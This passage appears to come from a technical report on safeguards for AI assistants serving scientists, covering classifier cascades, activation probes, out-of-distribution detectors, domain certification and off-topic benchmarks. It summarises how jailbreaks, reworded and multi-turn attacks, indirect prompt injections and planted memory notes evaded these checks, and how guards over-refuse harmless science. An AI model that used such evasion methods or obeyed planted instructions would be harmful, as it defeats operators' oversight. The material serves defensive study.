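Automatic detection can also miss new threats. In a comparison with their own system, Ming and colleagues found that AdaptiveGuard, which looks for unusual inputs and learns from them, failed to respond to two kinds of misinformation because the text looked ordinary. A scientific guard could likewise miss a new hazard described in standard laboratory language.

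Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent adds new attacks to its stored collections instead of retraining. Its operator can choose how often it searches for new attacks, for example weekly or monthly.

Quick fixes can also increase false positives. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic (2026) trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour, even though it had concluded that the behaviour was only routine defensive work that several other models could also do.

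Peng and colleagues point out that quick retraining works best when each failure does limited harm, or when an attacker needs access over a long period. In either case, the developer has time to notice the attack and respond. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, the attacker may already have them by the time the update is made.

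## Screening in stages and reading the model's activations

A classifier large enough to judge technical material well takes a lot of compute to run on every exchange, and most exchanges are plainly harmless. Developers therefore build cascades, in which a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

### Escalating instead of refusing

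When a single classifier decides whether to refuse, each false positive leaves a user without an answer. In a cascade, a false positive at the first stage only adds some computation and perhaps a short delay, because the second stage can still allow the exchange. Developers can therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly everything harmful, even though many harmless requests will also exceed it.

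Suppose 100,000 exchanges include 10 harmful ones, and a low-compute check flags 98% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. If the system refused every flagged exchange, it would refuse about 5,000 harmless ones. If it instead sent the flagged exchanges to a second check that flags 1% of the harmless ones it receives, it would refuse about 50.

The drawback is that a harmful exchange the first check passes never reaches the second, so the cascade can't catch more than its first stage does. If the second check in this example catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the two together catch 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

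The computing cost depends on how much traffic moves up:

average cost = cost of first check + share escalated × cost of second check.

In Anthropic's first cascade of exchange classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used a first classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of that because it runs on every exchange.

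This cascade used less than a fifth of the computing of the earlier single exchange classifier, although much of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. It refused about the same share of real traffic, and attackers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate. To reduce computing much further, Anthropic needed a first check that used less of it.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

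A first check can screen for topic rather than harm, as the fast first tier of OpenAI's monitor does. For GPT-6 Astra, this tier consists of several topic classifiers, and any conversation that at least one of them flags goes to the slower reasoning model in the second tier.

The monitor also restricts some dual-use help that the model's training does not make it refuse. In biology, this includes help with troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses and scaling up restricted processes.

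A request's subject is usually easier to recognise than its intent. A question about growing cells is about biology whoever asks it, so a small classifier can identify the topic reasonably well. But a topic filter saves much less for a biology laboratory than for a general chat service, because nearly all of the laboratory's questions would go to the slower model. A request disguised to not look like biology could also get past the first tier.

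Some of OpenAI's topic classifiers read the model's activations, as do the classifiers that can pause an answer partway. Activation patterns differ between models, so the company has to train and tune the pausing classifiers separately for each model. It trains the model's refusals separately from the monitors, so that the two layers are less likely to make the same mistakes.

The separation became useful with the next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that release's system card, reports that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. For the same release, SecureBio found that the production safeguards made up for an early variant's weak refusals.

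There is less public evidence about the monitor's accuracy. OpenAI reports that the reasoning model in the second tier performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. It tests the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real use and invented examples of rare threats. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary biologist would encounter a false positive.

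### How a linear probe works

Reading activations is cheap because the model computes them anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and adds a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

Here the a's are the activations at one token, the w's are the weights, and b is the constant. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.2 and a constant of −1. The score z would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 80%, while a score of zero corresponds to 50%.

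Real probes use many more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that processes each token in a series of layers. A probe that read every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe may also benefit from the main model's broader training, since the activations should contain some of the model's understanding of specialist notation. The probe still has to learn from labelled examples which patterns indicate harm, so unfamiliar material can mislead it too. It also needs access to the model's activations. A laboratory that runs an open model can train its own probe, but one that uses a commercial model over the internet generally depends on the provider.

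### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it has to give a score after every token, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. In ordinary training, every token of the harmful answer is labeled harmful and every token of the other is labeled harmless. The shared paragraph therefore gets both labels, and the probe learns to give this harmless text a nearly 50% probability of being harmful.

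Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They average the scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) ÷ M, where m = M.

Averaging over a window of 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from making the text look harmful. One score of 12 among fifteen scores of −2 gives an average of about −1.1, while sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 still average 3. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only has to store one number.

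They also weight the training error towards the tokens that look most harmful:

weight of token t = e^(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of e^(z̄ ÷ τ) over all tokens.

The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the tokens with the highest scores. A very high temperature gives all tokens nearly equal weight, and a very low one gives almost all the weight to the top-scoring token. Anthropic used a temperature of 1. The table shows an example with three tokens whose averaged scores are −2, 0 and 3, using the usual error measure for yes-or-no predictions.

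| Averaged score | Weight | Error if the exchange is harmful | Error if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0064 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.0471 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.9465 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| **All three, equal weights** | | **0.96** | **1.29** |
| **All three, weighted** | | **0.09** | **2.92** |

If the exchange is harmful, the high score at the harmful point is correct, and the weighting removes almost all of the penalty for the low score on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the confident score of 3 is a false alarm, and the weighting more than doubles the penalty for it. This weighting is useful in a system that checks an answer as it is generated, because one confident mistake can block everything that follows.

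Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards and whose attempts were not in the training data. Either change alone reduced the attack success rate, and the two together reduced it most. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

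In this test, nobody adapted their attacks to the probe, and the researchers truncated every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. Scientists can easily exceed that length by uploading several papers or a large instrument log.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The probe and the larger classifier tended to misjudge different attacks, more so than two ordinary classifiers did. Averaging their scores therefore caught more attacks than either alone. In Anthropic's production system, the probe watches every exchange and escalates when its score passes a threshold. The classifier built on Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

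final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. This combined score is slightly on the harmful side, even though the classifier's own score indicates harmless. Whether the system refuses depends on the final threshold.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of what it received.

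The safeguards used 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's older system of separate input and output classifiers. Most of the gain over the first cascade follows from the formula for average computing. If the first check uses almost no computing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the first cascade. That is about an eighth, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The first cascade refused 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the new system flagged, so the false positive rate did not improve.

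### What one successful attack can show

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

That is good evidence that serious failures were rare under these conditions. If one attempt in 20,000 had produced such an attack, the testers would have found about ten.

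One find is too few to show that the new system is more robust than the older ones. At the discovery rate of the single exchange classifier, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.8 finds on average. If finds arrive independently, the chance of seeing one or none is

e^−1.8 × (1 + 1.8) ≈ 0.46.

So a system no better than the exchange classifier would do this well nearly half the time. Even at the higher discovery rate of the older system with separate classifiers, there would be at most one discovery about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and showing participants some questions and grading criteria. These changes could have made attacks easier or harder to find.

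The result also depends on who tested the system. In the bounty programme for the first cascade, attackers made 569,000 attempts and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, none of which worked fully on every question. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, which is roughly what a determined and well-funded attacker might have. The production system replaced that cascade's first stage, and its clean record comes from a similar bounty programme.

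### More false alarms on harmless science

For scientists, the most important finding in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, even though Cunningham and colleagues had set both to refuse 0.1% of the everyday conversations in WildChat. The paper gives no figure for the difference.

One possible explanation is that a simple weighted sum of activations detects a hazardous subject more easily than the purpose of the request. A question about vaccine safety and a request for help with a weapon may share many of the activations linked to that subject. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

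In the production system, the probe decides what to escalate and also contributes 55% of the final score, so its extra false positives can remain even when the classifier disagrees. If the probe only decided what to escalate, the classifier could clear them. For example, if the probe gives a harmless toxicology question a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2 (about a 12% chance of harm), the final score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.3, or about a 79% chance of harm. The classifier would have to give the question about −4.9 to bring the final score down to zero.

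The overall rate of 0.05% doesn't show whether this happens often. If specialist science made up 1% of traffic and the system wrongly flagged 2% of it, these errors would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, but specialists would get false alarms 40 times as often as that rate suggests. An operator of a scientific service would have to measure the rate on its own users' questions. It could also give the classifier more weight in the final score, but equal weights were close to the best setting against attacks, so moving far from them would probably let more attacks through.

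### Google's probes and very long inputs

Length creates another problem for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using probes that read the user's input but not the answer. As in dual-use science, many harmless cybersecurity requests, such as checking code for weaknesses, look much like harmful ones.

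To make long test inputs, the researchers surrounded short requests with entire codebases. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, so the long ones tested how well each design worked at unfamiliar lengths.

A simple probe that averages its score over the entire input almost always fails this test. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and everything else scores −1. The average is 2 in a 200-token message but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token input, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful passage.

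Using the highest score instead of the average avoids that dilution but produces false alarms. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless 1,000-token message would trigger the probe about 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token input about 59% of the time.

The design Kramár and colleagues selected lies between the two. It passes the activations through a small neural network, computes a weighted average in every window of 10 tokens, and takes the highest of those averages. A short harmful passage can fill a window, while one stray token usually has less influence. Anthropic's 16-token window works similarly.

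The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
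| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| Selected probe, highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but when trained only on short inputs it missed most of the long attacks. Training it on long inputs fixed this but took 22 times the resources, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' fast memory. The selected probe did nearly as well without any long training examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, found another design that performed about as well overall.

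The better design helped much less with other kinds of unfamiliar input. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training included such attacks. It also missed more than two fifths of the attacks that another model had reworded to be less obvious, about twice as many as Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

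Their cascade handles uncertainty differently from Anthropic's. It allows an input if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and consults a language model only for scores in between. When the cascade consulted Flash for 8% of inputs, it had a lower measured error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. In the same study, a cascade of this kind outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But a harmless request with a very high probe score is blocked without the language model checking it, so this first stage can tolerate fewer false positives than one that only escalates inputs.

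Google used these findings when it put probes for cyber misuse into its Gemini products. However, the measure used in the comparison counts a false alarm on an unrelated, everyday request 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question, and the examples for setting the thresholds contained no harmless security questions. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. A laboratory that set its thresholds the same way could expect a similar gap in its own field.

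## Recognising questions outside a system's scope

Most of the guards described so far estimate whether a request is harmful. A laboratory that builds an assistant for one job can also check whether a question belongs to that job, without listing every possible danger. But many detectors do this by measuring how unusual a question looks, and an assistant built for research may be meant to answer unusual questions.

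### Unfamiliar, off-topic and harmful

Whether a question is unfamiliar depends on the data a system was trained on. Whether it is off-topic depends on the job the operator chose for the system, and whether it is harmful depends on what someone could do with the answer. The table shows three requests to the battery laboratory's assistant, assuming its guard model was trained on ordinary English conversation.

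| Request | Unfamiliar | Off-topic | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a raw export from the test machine | Yes | No | No |
| Write a letter disputing a parking fine | No | Yes | No |
| Word a report so that a customer won't notice a cell overheats | No | No | Yes |

Each property occurs here without the other two, so none of them implies another.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of the text probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

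perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, their product is 0.004 and the perplexity is about 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity filter blocks text that scores above a threshold. Fluent attacks score below that threshold, which probably explains why the filter that Zizzo and colleagues tested caught so few attacks.

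Such a filter can misclassify formulas and sequences as gibberish. In an English sentence, grammar and meaning narrow down the next word. Proteins are built from 20 common amino acids, and a general language model may be poor at predicting which comes next. If it gave each one equal probability, the perplexity would be 20 with one letter per token and 400 with two, because there are 20 × 20 possible pairs. The sequence is hard to predict because it carries information that the model lacks, but the filter can't distinguish it from random characters.

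Averaging perplexity over the whole message doesn't necessarily help. If a biologist writes 30 tokens of English with a perplexity of 4 and pastes in a sequence of 60 single-letter tokens with a perplexity of 20, the whole message has a perplexity of about 12. A longer sequence would raise that figure even if the question stayed the same.

### Classifier confidence

A second kind of score comes from a classifier that sorts questions into known topics. The classifier gives each topic a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

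P(topic) = e^(z of that topic) ÷ sum of e^z over all topics.

The detector treats a question as unfamiliar if its highest topic probability is low. Suppose the battery laboratory's classifier knows two topics, cell chemistry and instrument repair. A question about how a faulty instrument might have damaged a cell could score 1 on both, which gives each topic a probability of 50%. The detector would flag this question even though it is within scope. The parking letter, which mentions a charge and a machine, could score 4 for instrument repair and 0 for chemistry. Its highest probability would then be 98%, so the detector would let it through.

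Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this mistake is built into the method. The probabilities show how sure the classifier is about which known topic to choose, assuming one of them is right. Their example is a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and confidently labels an aeroplane as one of the two.

### Distance from known questions

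The third approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The detector stores the embeddings of known, acceptable questions and measures how far a new question's embedding is from them.

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but real questions vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the average of the known questions and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, the score for a new question x is the squared distance:

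D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

When the directions are uncorrelated, this means dividing each squared difference by the variance in that direction and adding the results. For example, embeddings with only two numbers might have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 1.

| New question | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis score | Decision at 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | √17 ≈ 4.12 | 4² ÷ 4 + 1² ÷ 1 = 5 | Accept |
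| (1, 3) | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 1² ÷ 4 + 3² ÷ 1 = 9.25 | Reject |

The detector rejects the question that is nearer in ordinary distance. That question's difference of 3 in the second direction is three standard deviations, while the other's difference of 4 in the first direction is only two, and known questions often vary that much. If known questions follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the cut-off of 5.99 accepts 95% of them and, by design, rejects the other 5%.

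The correction can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two distances on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.944, and ordinary distance had 0.733.

Distance-based detection works only if the embedding captures the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's training had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from cats. In larger image models, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one set were often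 worse for another. A text embedding could fail in the same way if it captures the subject of a chemistry question but not, say, the quantity that makes it unusual.

A method that is better at detecting unusual inputs is not necessarily better at predicting wrong answers. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that distance-like methods were better than the system's confidence at spotting unusual medical images, but worse at predicting its mistakes.

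### Guardrails trained only on normal use

Some recent guardrails learn from acceptable questions alone. Trust The Typical (T3), a system from Ganguly and colleagues, starts with about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections and represents each one with three embedding models. For each new prompt, T3 calculates four measures per model of the prompt's position relative to neighbouring prompts, such as how many safe prompts have the new prompt in their immediate neighbourhood. A statistical model of the usual values of these 12 measures then scores the prompt.

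T3's developers report how many safe prompts it flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. On a collection of offensive posts, the better of T3's two versions flagged 2% of safe prompts, while Google's Perspective API flagged 52%. T3 did less well on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help. The better version on that test flagged 58.5% of safe prompts, while a version of Llama Guard that outputs a continuous score flagged 36%. Many harmful requests are politely worded questions, so they may not look very atypical.

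T3 flagged less than 1% of safe prompts when detecting policy violations involving code, and Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature. But the safe prompts in that test came from the same general collections as the training data, so T3 could have scored well partly by separating code from everyday requests. A fairer test for a laboratory would check whether T3 can distinguish harmful code from harmless code. T3 also puts off-topic questions in the same category as harmful ones, so a reader can't tell from its score which response a flagged question needs.

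On the other hand, T3 needs few examples. Its AUC approached 0.9 with about 1,000 safe prompts, so a laboratory could plausibly retrain it on its own past questions, including those with formulas and instrument files. Someone would first have to check that those questions were acceptable.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents the detector that Ming and colleagues compared with their own system. It learns from 12,233 unsafe prompts as well as 6,905 safe ones, and treats ordinary harmful requests as familiar and new styles of jailbreak as unfamiliar. This separates harm from unfamiliarity better than T3 does, but it means the guard needs examples of harmful prompts.

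Detectors can also check whether a text is on topic. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that roughly match recognisable concepts. Their method keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and counts how often one feature follows another from one layer to the next in on-topic text. A new text looks off-topic if its transitions are rare.

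Shaheen and Mendelson tested detection of off-topic news articles, treating each of four subjects in turn as the permitted one. When set to catch 95% of the off-topic articles, the newer method, using a small Gemma model, wrongly flagged between 3% and 51% of the on-topic ones. An older method, which compares a text's probability under a general model with its probability under a copy tuned on the permitted subject, wrongly flagged 67% to 80%. The older method did far better when the off-topic text came from an entirely different source, wrongly flagging less than 1% with the same small model. Both methods struggled with a collection of 150 narrow kinds of request, such as different banking tasks.

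Some of the articles counted as errors arguably belonged to the permitted subject. When business was permitted, the technology articles that the detector accepted most confidently were about topics such as Intel's profits. When technology was permitted, it accepted business articles about new software. Research often crosses subject boundaries, so a laboratory would have to decide how to classify such cases before any detector could get them right.

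### Domain certification

All these methods rely on tests, and an attacker may find a prompt that the tests did not include. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. The guarantee, called a domain certificate, is an upper limit on the probability that the system will give any particular off-topic answer from a chosen set.

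The VALID algorithm uses two models. L is a capable general model that generates an answer y to a prompt x. G, the guide model, is much smaller and was trained only on text in the permitted subject. G evaluates y without receiving x.

1. L writes an answer of N tokens.
2. VALID calculates L(y|x), the probability that L would write this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that G gives to the same words.
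3. It accepts the answer if log₂(L(y|x) ÷ G(y)) ≤ k × N, where k is a limit that the operator chooses.
4. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in all. If every answer fails, the system declines to answer.

The rule rejects answers to which L assigns a much higher probability than G does. Multiplying k by N keeps the rule from rejecting long answers just because small differences per token add up.

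The limit on the complete system, M, follows in a few steps. VALID can release an answer only if L(y|x) is no more than 2^(kN) × G(y). L(y|x) is also the chance that L writes that answer on any one try, so the chance of writing and releasing it on that try can't exceed the same amount. Adding up T tries gives

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker can reword it to change L's output but not the probability that G assigns to a particular answer.

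Suppose k is 3, T is 5, and L writes 20-token answers, giving each token a probability of 0.5. The guide model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in an on-topic answer and 0.01 in an off-topic one.

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| log₂(L ÷ G) | 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 | 20 × log₂ 50 ≈ 113 |
| Decision when k × N = 60 | Accept | Reject |
| Upper limit for any prompt | 2⁶⁰ × 5 × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.06 | 2⁶⁰ × 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²² |

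L alone would give either answer with a probability of about one in a million. The on-topic answer's limit of 0.06 is far above that, so it doesn't restrict that answer, while the off-topic answer becomes almost impossible. Limits are much weaker for short answers. If an answer has three tokens and G gives each a probability of 0.05, the limit is 2⁹ × 5 × 0.05³, or 0.32.

### How VALID performed

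Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, and G was a 184-million-parameter model trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic answers came from a general question-answering dataset. When k was set to reject 10% of on-topic answers, at least 95% of off-topic answers had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three subjects.

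Stricter certificates reduce the number of correct answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. These scores count a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and VALID would accept a reference answer, so they don't measure the quality of the answers L writes. Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the rejection of on-topic answers at many settings and made the limit only five times weaker.

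VALID did much worse on medical exam questions from MMLU. Even with a certificate of 1, which provides no guarantee, the system scored only 37.1%. The questions were on-topic, but they differed in form from the research questions G was trained on. The system could also perform poorly on a scientist's on-topic questions if they use a new notation.

### What the certificate does not guarantee

The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, but not the total probability of giving an off-topic answer. With 10²² possible off-topic answers, each limited to 6 × 10⁻²², the limits would add up to 6, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The number of possible texts is far larger than 10²². Emde and colleagues also check the limit on a finite collection of answers, so the limit could be weaker for an answer outside that collection.

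In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) estimate limits on the total probability of harmful output for one given prompt. VALID's limit covers every prompt, but only one answer at a time. Neither method limits the total probability of bad answers across all prompts, which is the figure an operator would most like to have.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that on-topic answers are safe or correct. G captures meaning only to a limited extent, so it may rate a wrong dose about as plausible as the right one. A chemistry assistant with a perfect certificate could still give dangerous chemistry advice. And because G doesn't receive the prompt, an answer that fits the subject but not the question can pass. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

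### How well models stay on task

Most operators describe the assistant's job in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They use "operational safety" to mean the ability to accept suitable questions and refuse unsuitable ones. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments, and gave each assistant 50 suitable questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions in English. They then had another model rewrite the off-topic questions to look like part of the assistant's job.

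The overall score combines A, the share of suitable questions accepted, with R, the average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R).

| Model | Suitable accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
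| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between scores on plain and disguised questions is more informative, because it shows that testing only plain questions can make a weak restriction look strong. When Llama-3.3 was acting as a personnel assistant, answering one disguised question also lowered its refusal rate for further disguised questions from 69% to 3%.

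Lei and colleagues added a reminder after the user's message. Telling the model to return to its system prompt raised Llama-3.3's score to 95%, but it also cut the share of suitable questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97% to 57%. Asking the model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering raised GPT-5's score from 89% to 92%.

The off-topic questions were harmless, so a low score doesn't mean a model would help with something dangerous. Some disguised questions also resemble legitimate side tasks. A scientist who asks a chemistry assistant to convert a fraction probably wants the answer, and a system that refused would score better but be less useful.

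### Training a model to stay on task

Operators who can modify a model have other options. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to limit small open models to their intended tasks, and found system prompts insufficient. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of accepted and refused tasks worked best when the refused examples were diverse. Circuit breaking generalised better when there were only a few kinds of refused example, and applying it after fine-tuning often kept the benefits of both.

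In a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to limit Llama models to science, technology and mathematics. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on exam questions. A successful restriction keeps the first figure high and pushes the other two towards zero.

| Method | Science and mathematics | Humanities | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
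| No restriction | 50.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.3% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Instruction to reject | 47.6% | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| Model classifies the question first | 48.6% | 54.5% | 65.3% |
| Probe on activations | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Only the probe enforced the boundary. It lowered accuracy on permitted subjects by about 7 points in this model, but from 38.2% to 20.1% in the 1-billion-parameter version. All the questions came from one exam collection with clear subject labels, and the results don't cover disguised questions, so the probe might do worse on real users' questions.

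### Choosing a response

When a detector flags a question, the operator still has to decide what to do with it. Refusal is the simplest response, but it suits few of the questions that a detector of unusual text will flag.

| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and redirect | Clearly off-topic requests, such as the parking letter | Wrongly turns away work that crosses subjects |
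| Ask a question | Unclear purpose, such as a data file with only "why?" | An attacker can invent a good reason |
| Retrieve sources | Findings newer than the training data | Sources may be wrong or planted |
| State uncertainty | Conflicting or thin evidence | The user may ignore the warning |
| Pass to a person | Serious consequences and no reliable source | Slow and expensive |

The system should check for harm first and repeat the check after any clarification or retrieval, since both add new text. A user's explanation can help the system work out what to answer, but it is weak evidence that a dangerous answer would be safe to give. Stating uncertainty doesn't make such an answer safe.

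Human review is practical only if the detector flags few questions. With 10,000 ordinary questions a day, a cut-off that rejects 5% of them would send 500 to reviewers. At five minutes each, that would take about 42 hours of work a day. Asking users to clarify or retrieving relevant documents first could resolve many of these cases and leave reviewers the ones where a mistake would matter most.

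## Guarding agents that search, run code and operate equipment

When an assistant gives a wrong or dangerous answer, a person decides whether to act on it, but an agent can act without waiting for that decision. It searches for papers, runs code and sends commands to instruments, and each result becomes part of the input for its next step. Its guardrails therefore have to handle instructions the user never wrote, harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps, and mistakes that can break equipment or injure someone.

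### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Planted instructions, or prompt injections, are harder to avoid in research than in ordinary chat. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that papers, datasets and code repositories are a research agent's main input, so a laboratory can't just keep outside text away from it. According to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), an attack can work as soon as the agent reads the planted text, even if it doesn't click on anything.

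*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents this way. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even the lowest rate could be a problem for an agent that reads many documents, since each planted document gives the attacker another attempt.

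Guard models built for chat may not protect agents well. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, found that chat-safety classifiers transferred poorly to instructions hidden in an agent's environment. One likely reason is that a planted instruction, such as a request to send a file somewhere, can be harmless in itself and wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, compared several ways of attacking a simulated chemistry agent. The agent could search the literature and, depending on the test, propose structures, predict properties, assess syntheses and store notes for later. The researchers used an attacking model to try to elicit a complete procedure for making a known hazardous substance. Without defences, agents built on four models released such a procedure in 25.6% of 1,728 runs, though nobody checked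 whether the procedures would work.

Attacks that unfolded over several steps were no more effective on average than direct requests, succeeding in 24.6% of runs compared with 28.9%. But a model that resists direct requests can still be vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Direct requests succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 5% of runs, while attacks that planted false notes in the agent's memory succeeded in 33%. The 33% figure comes from only 24 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

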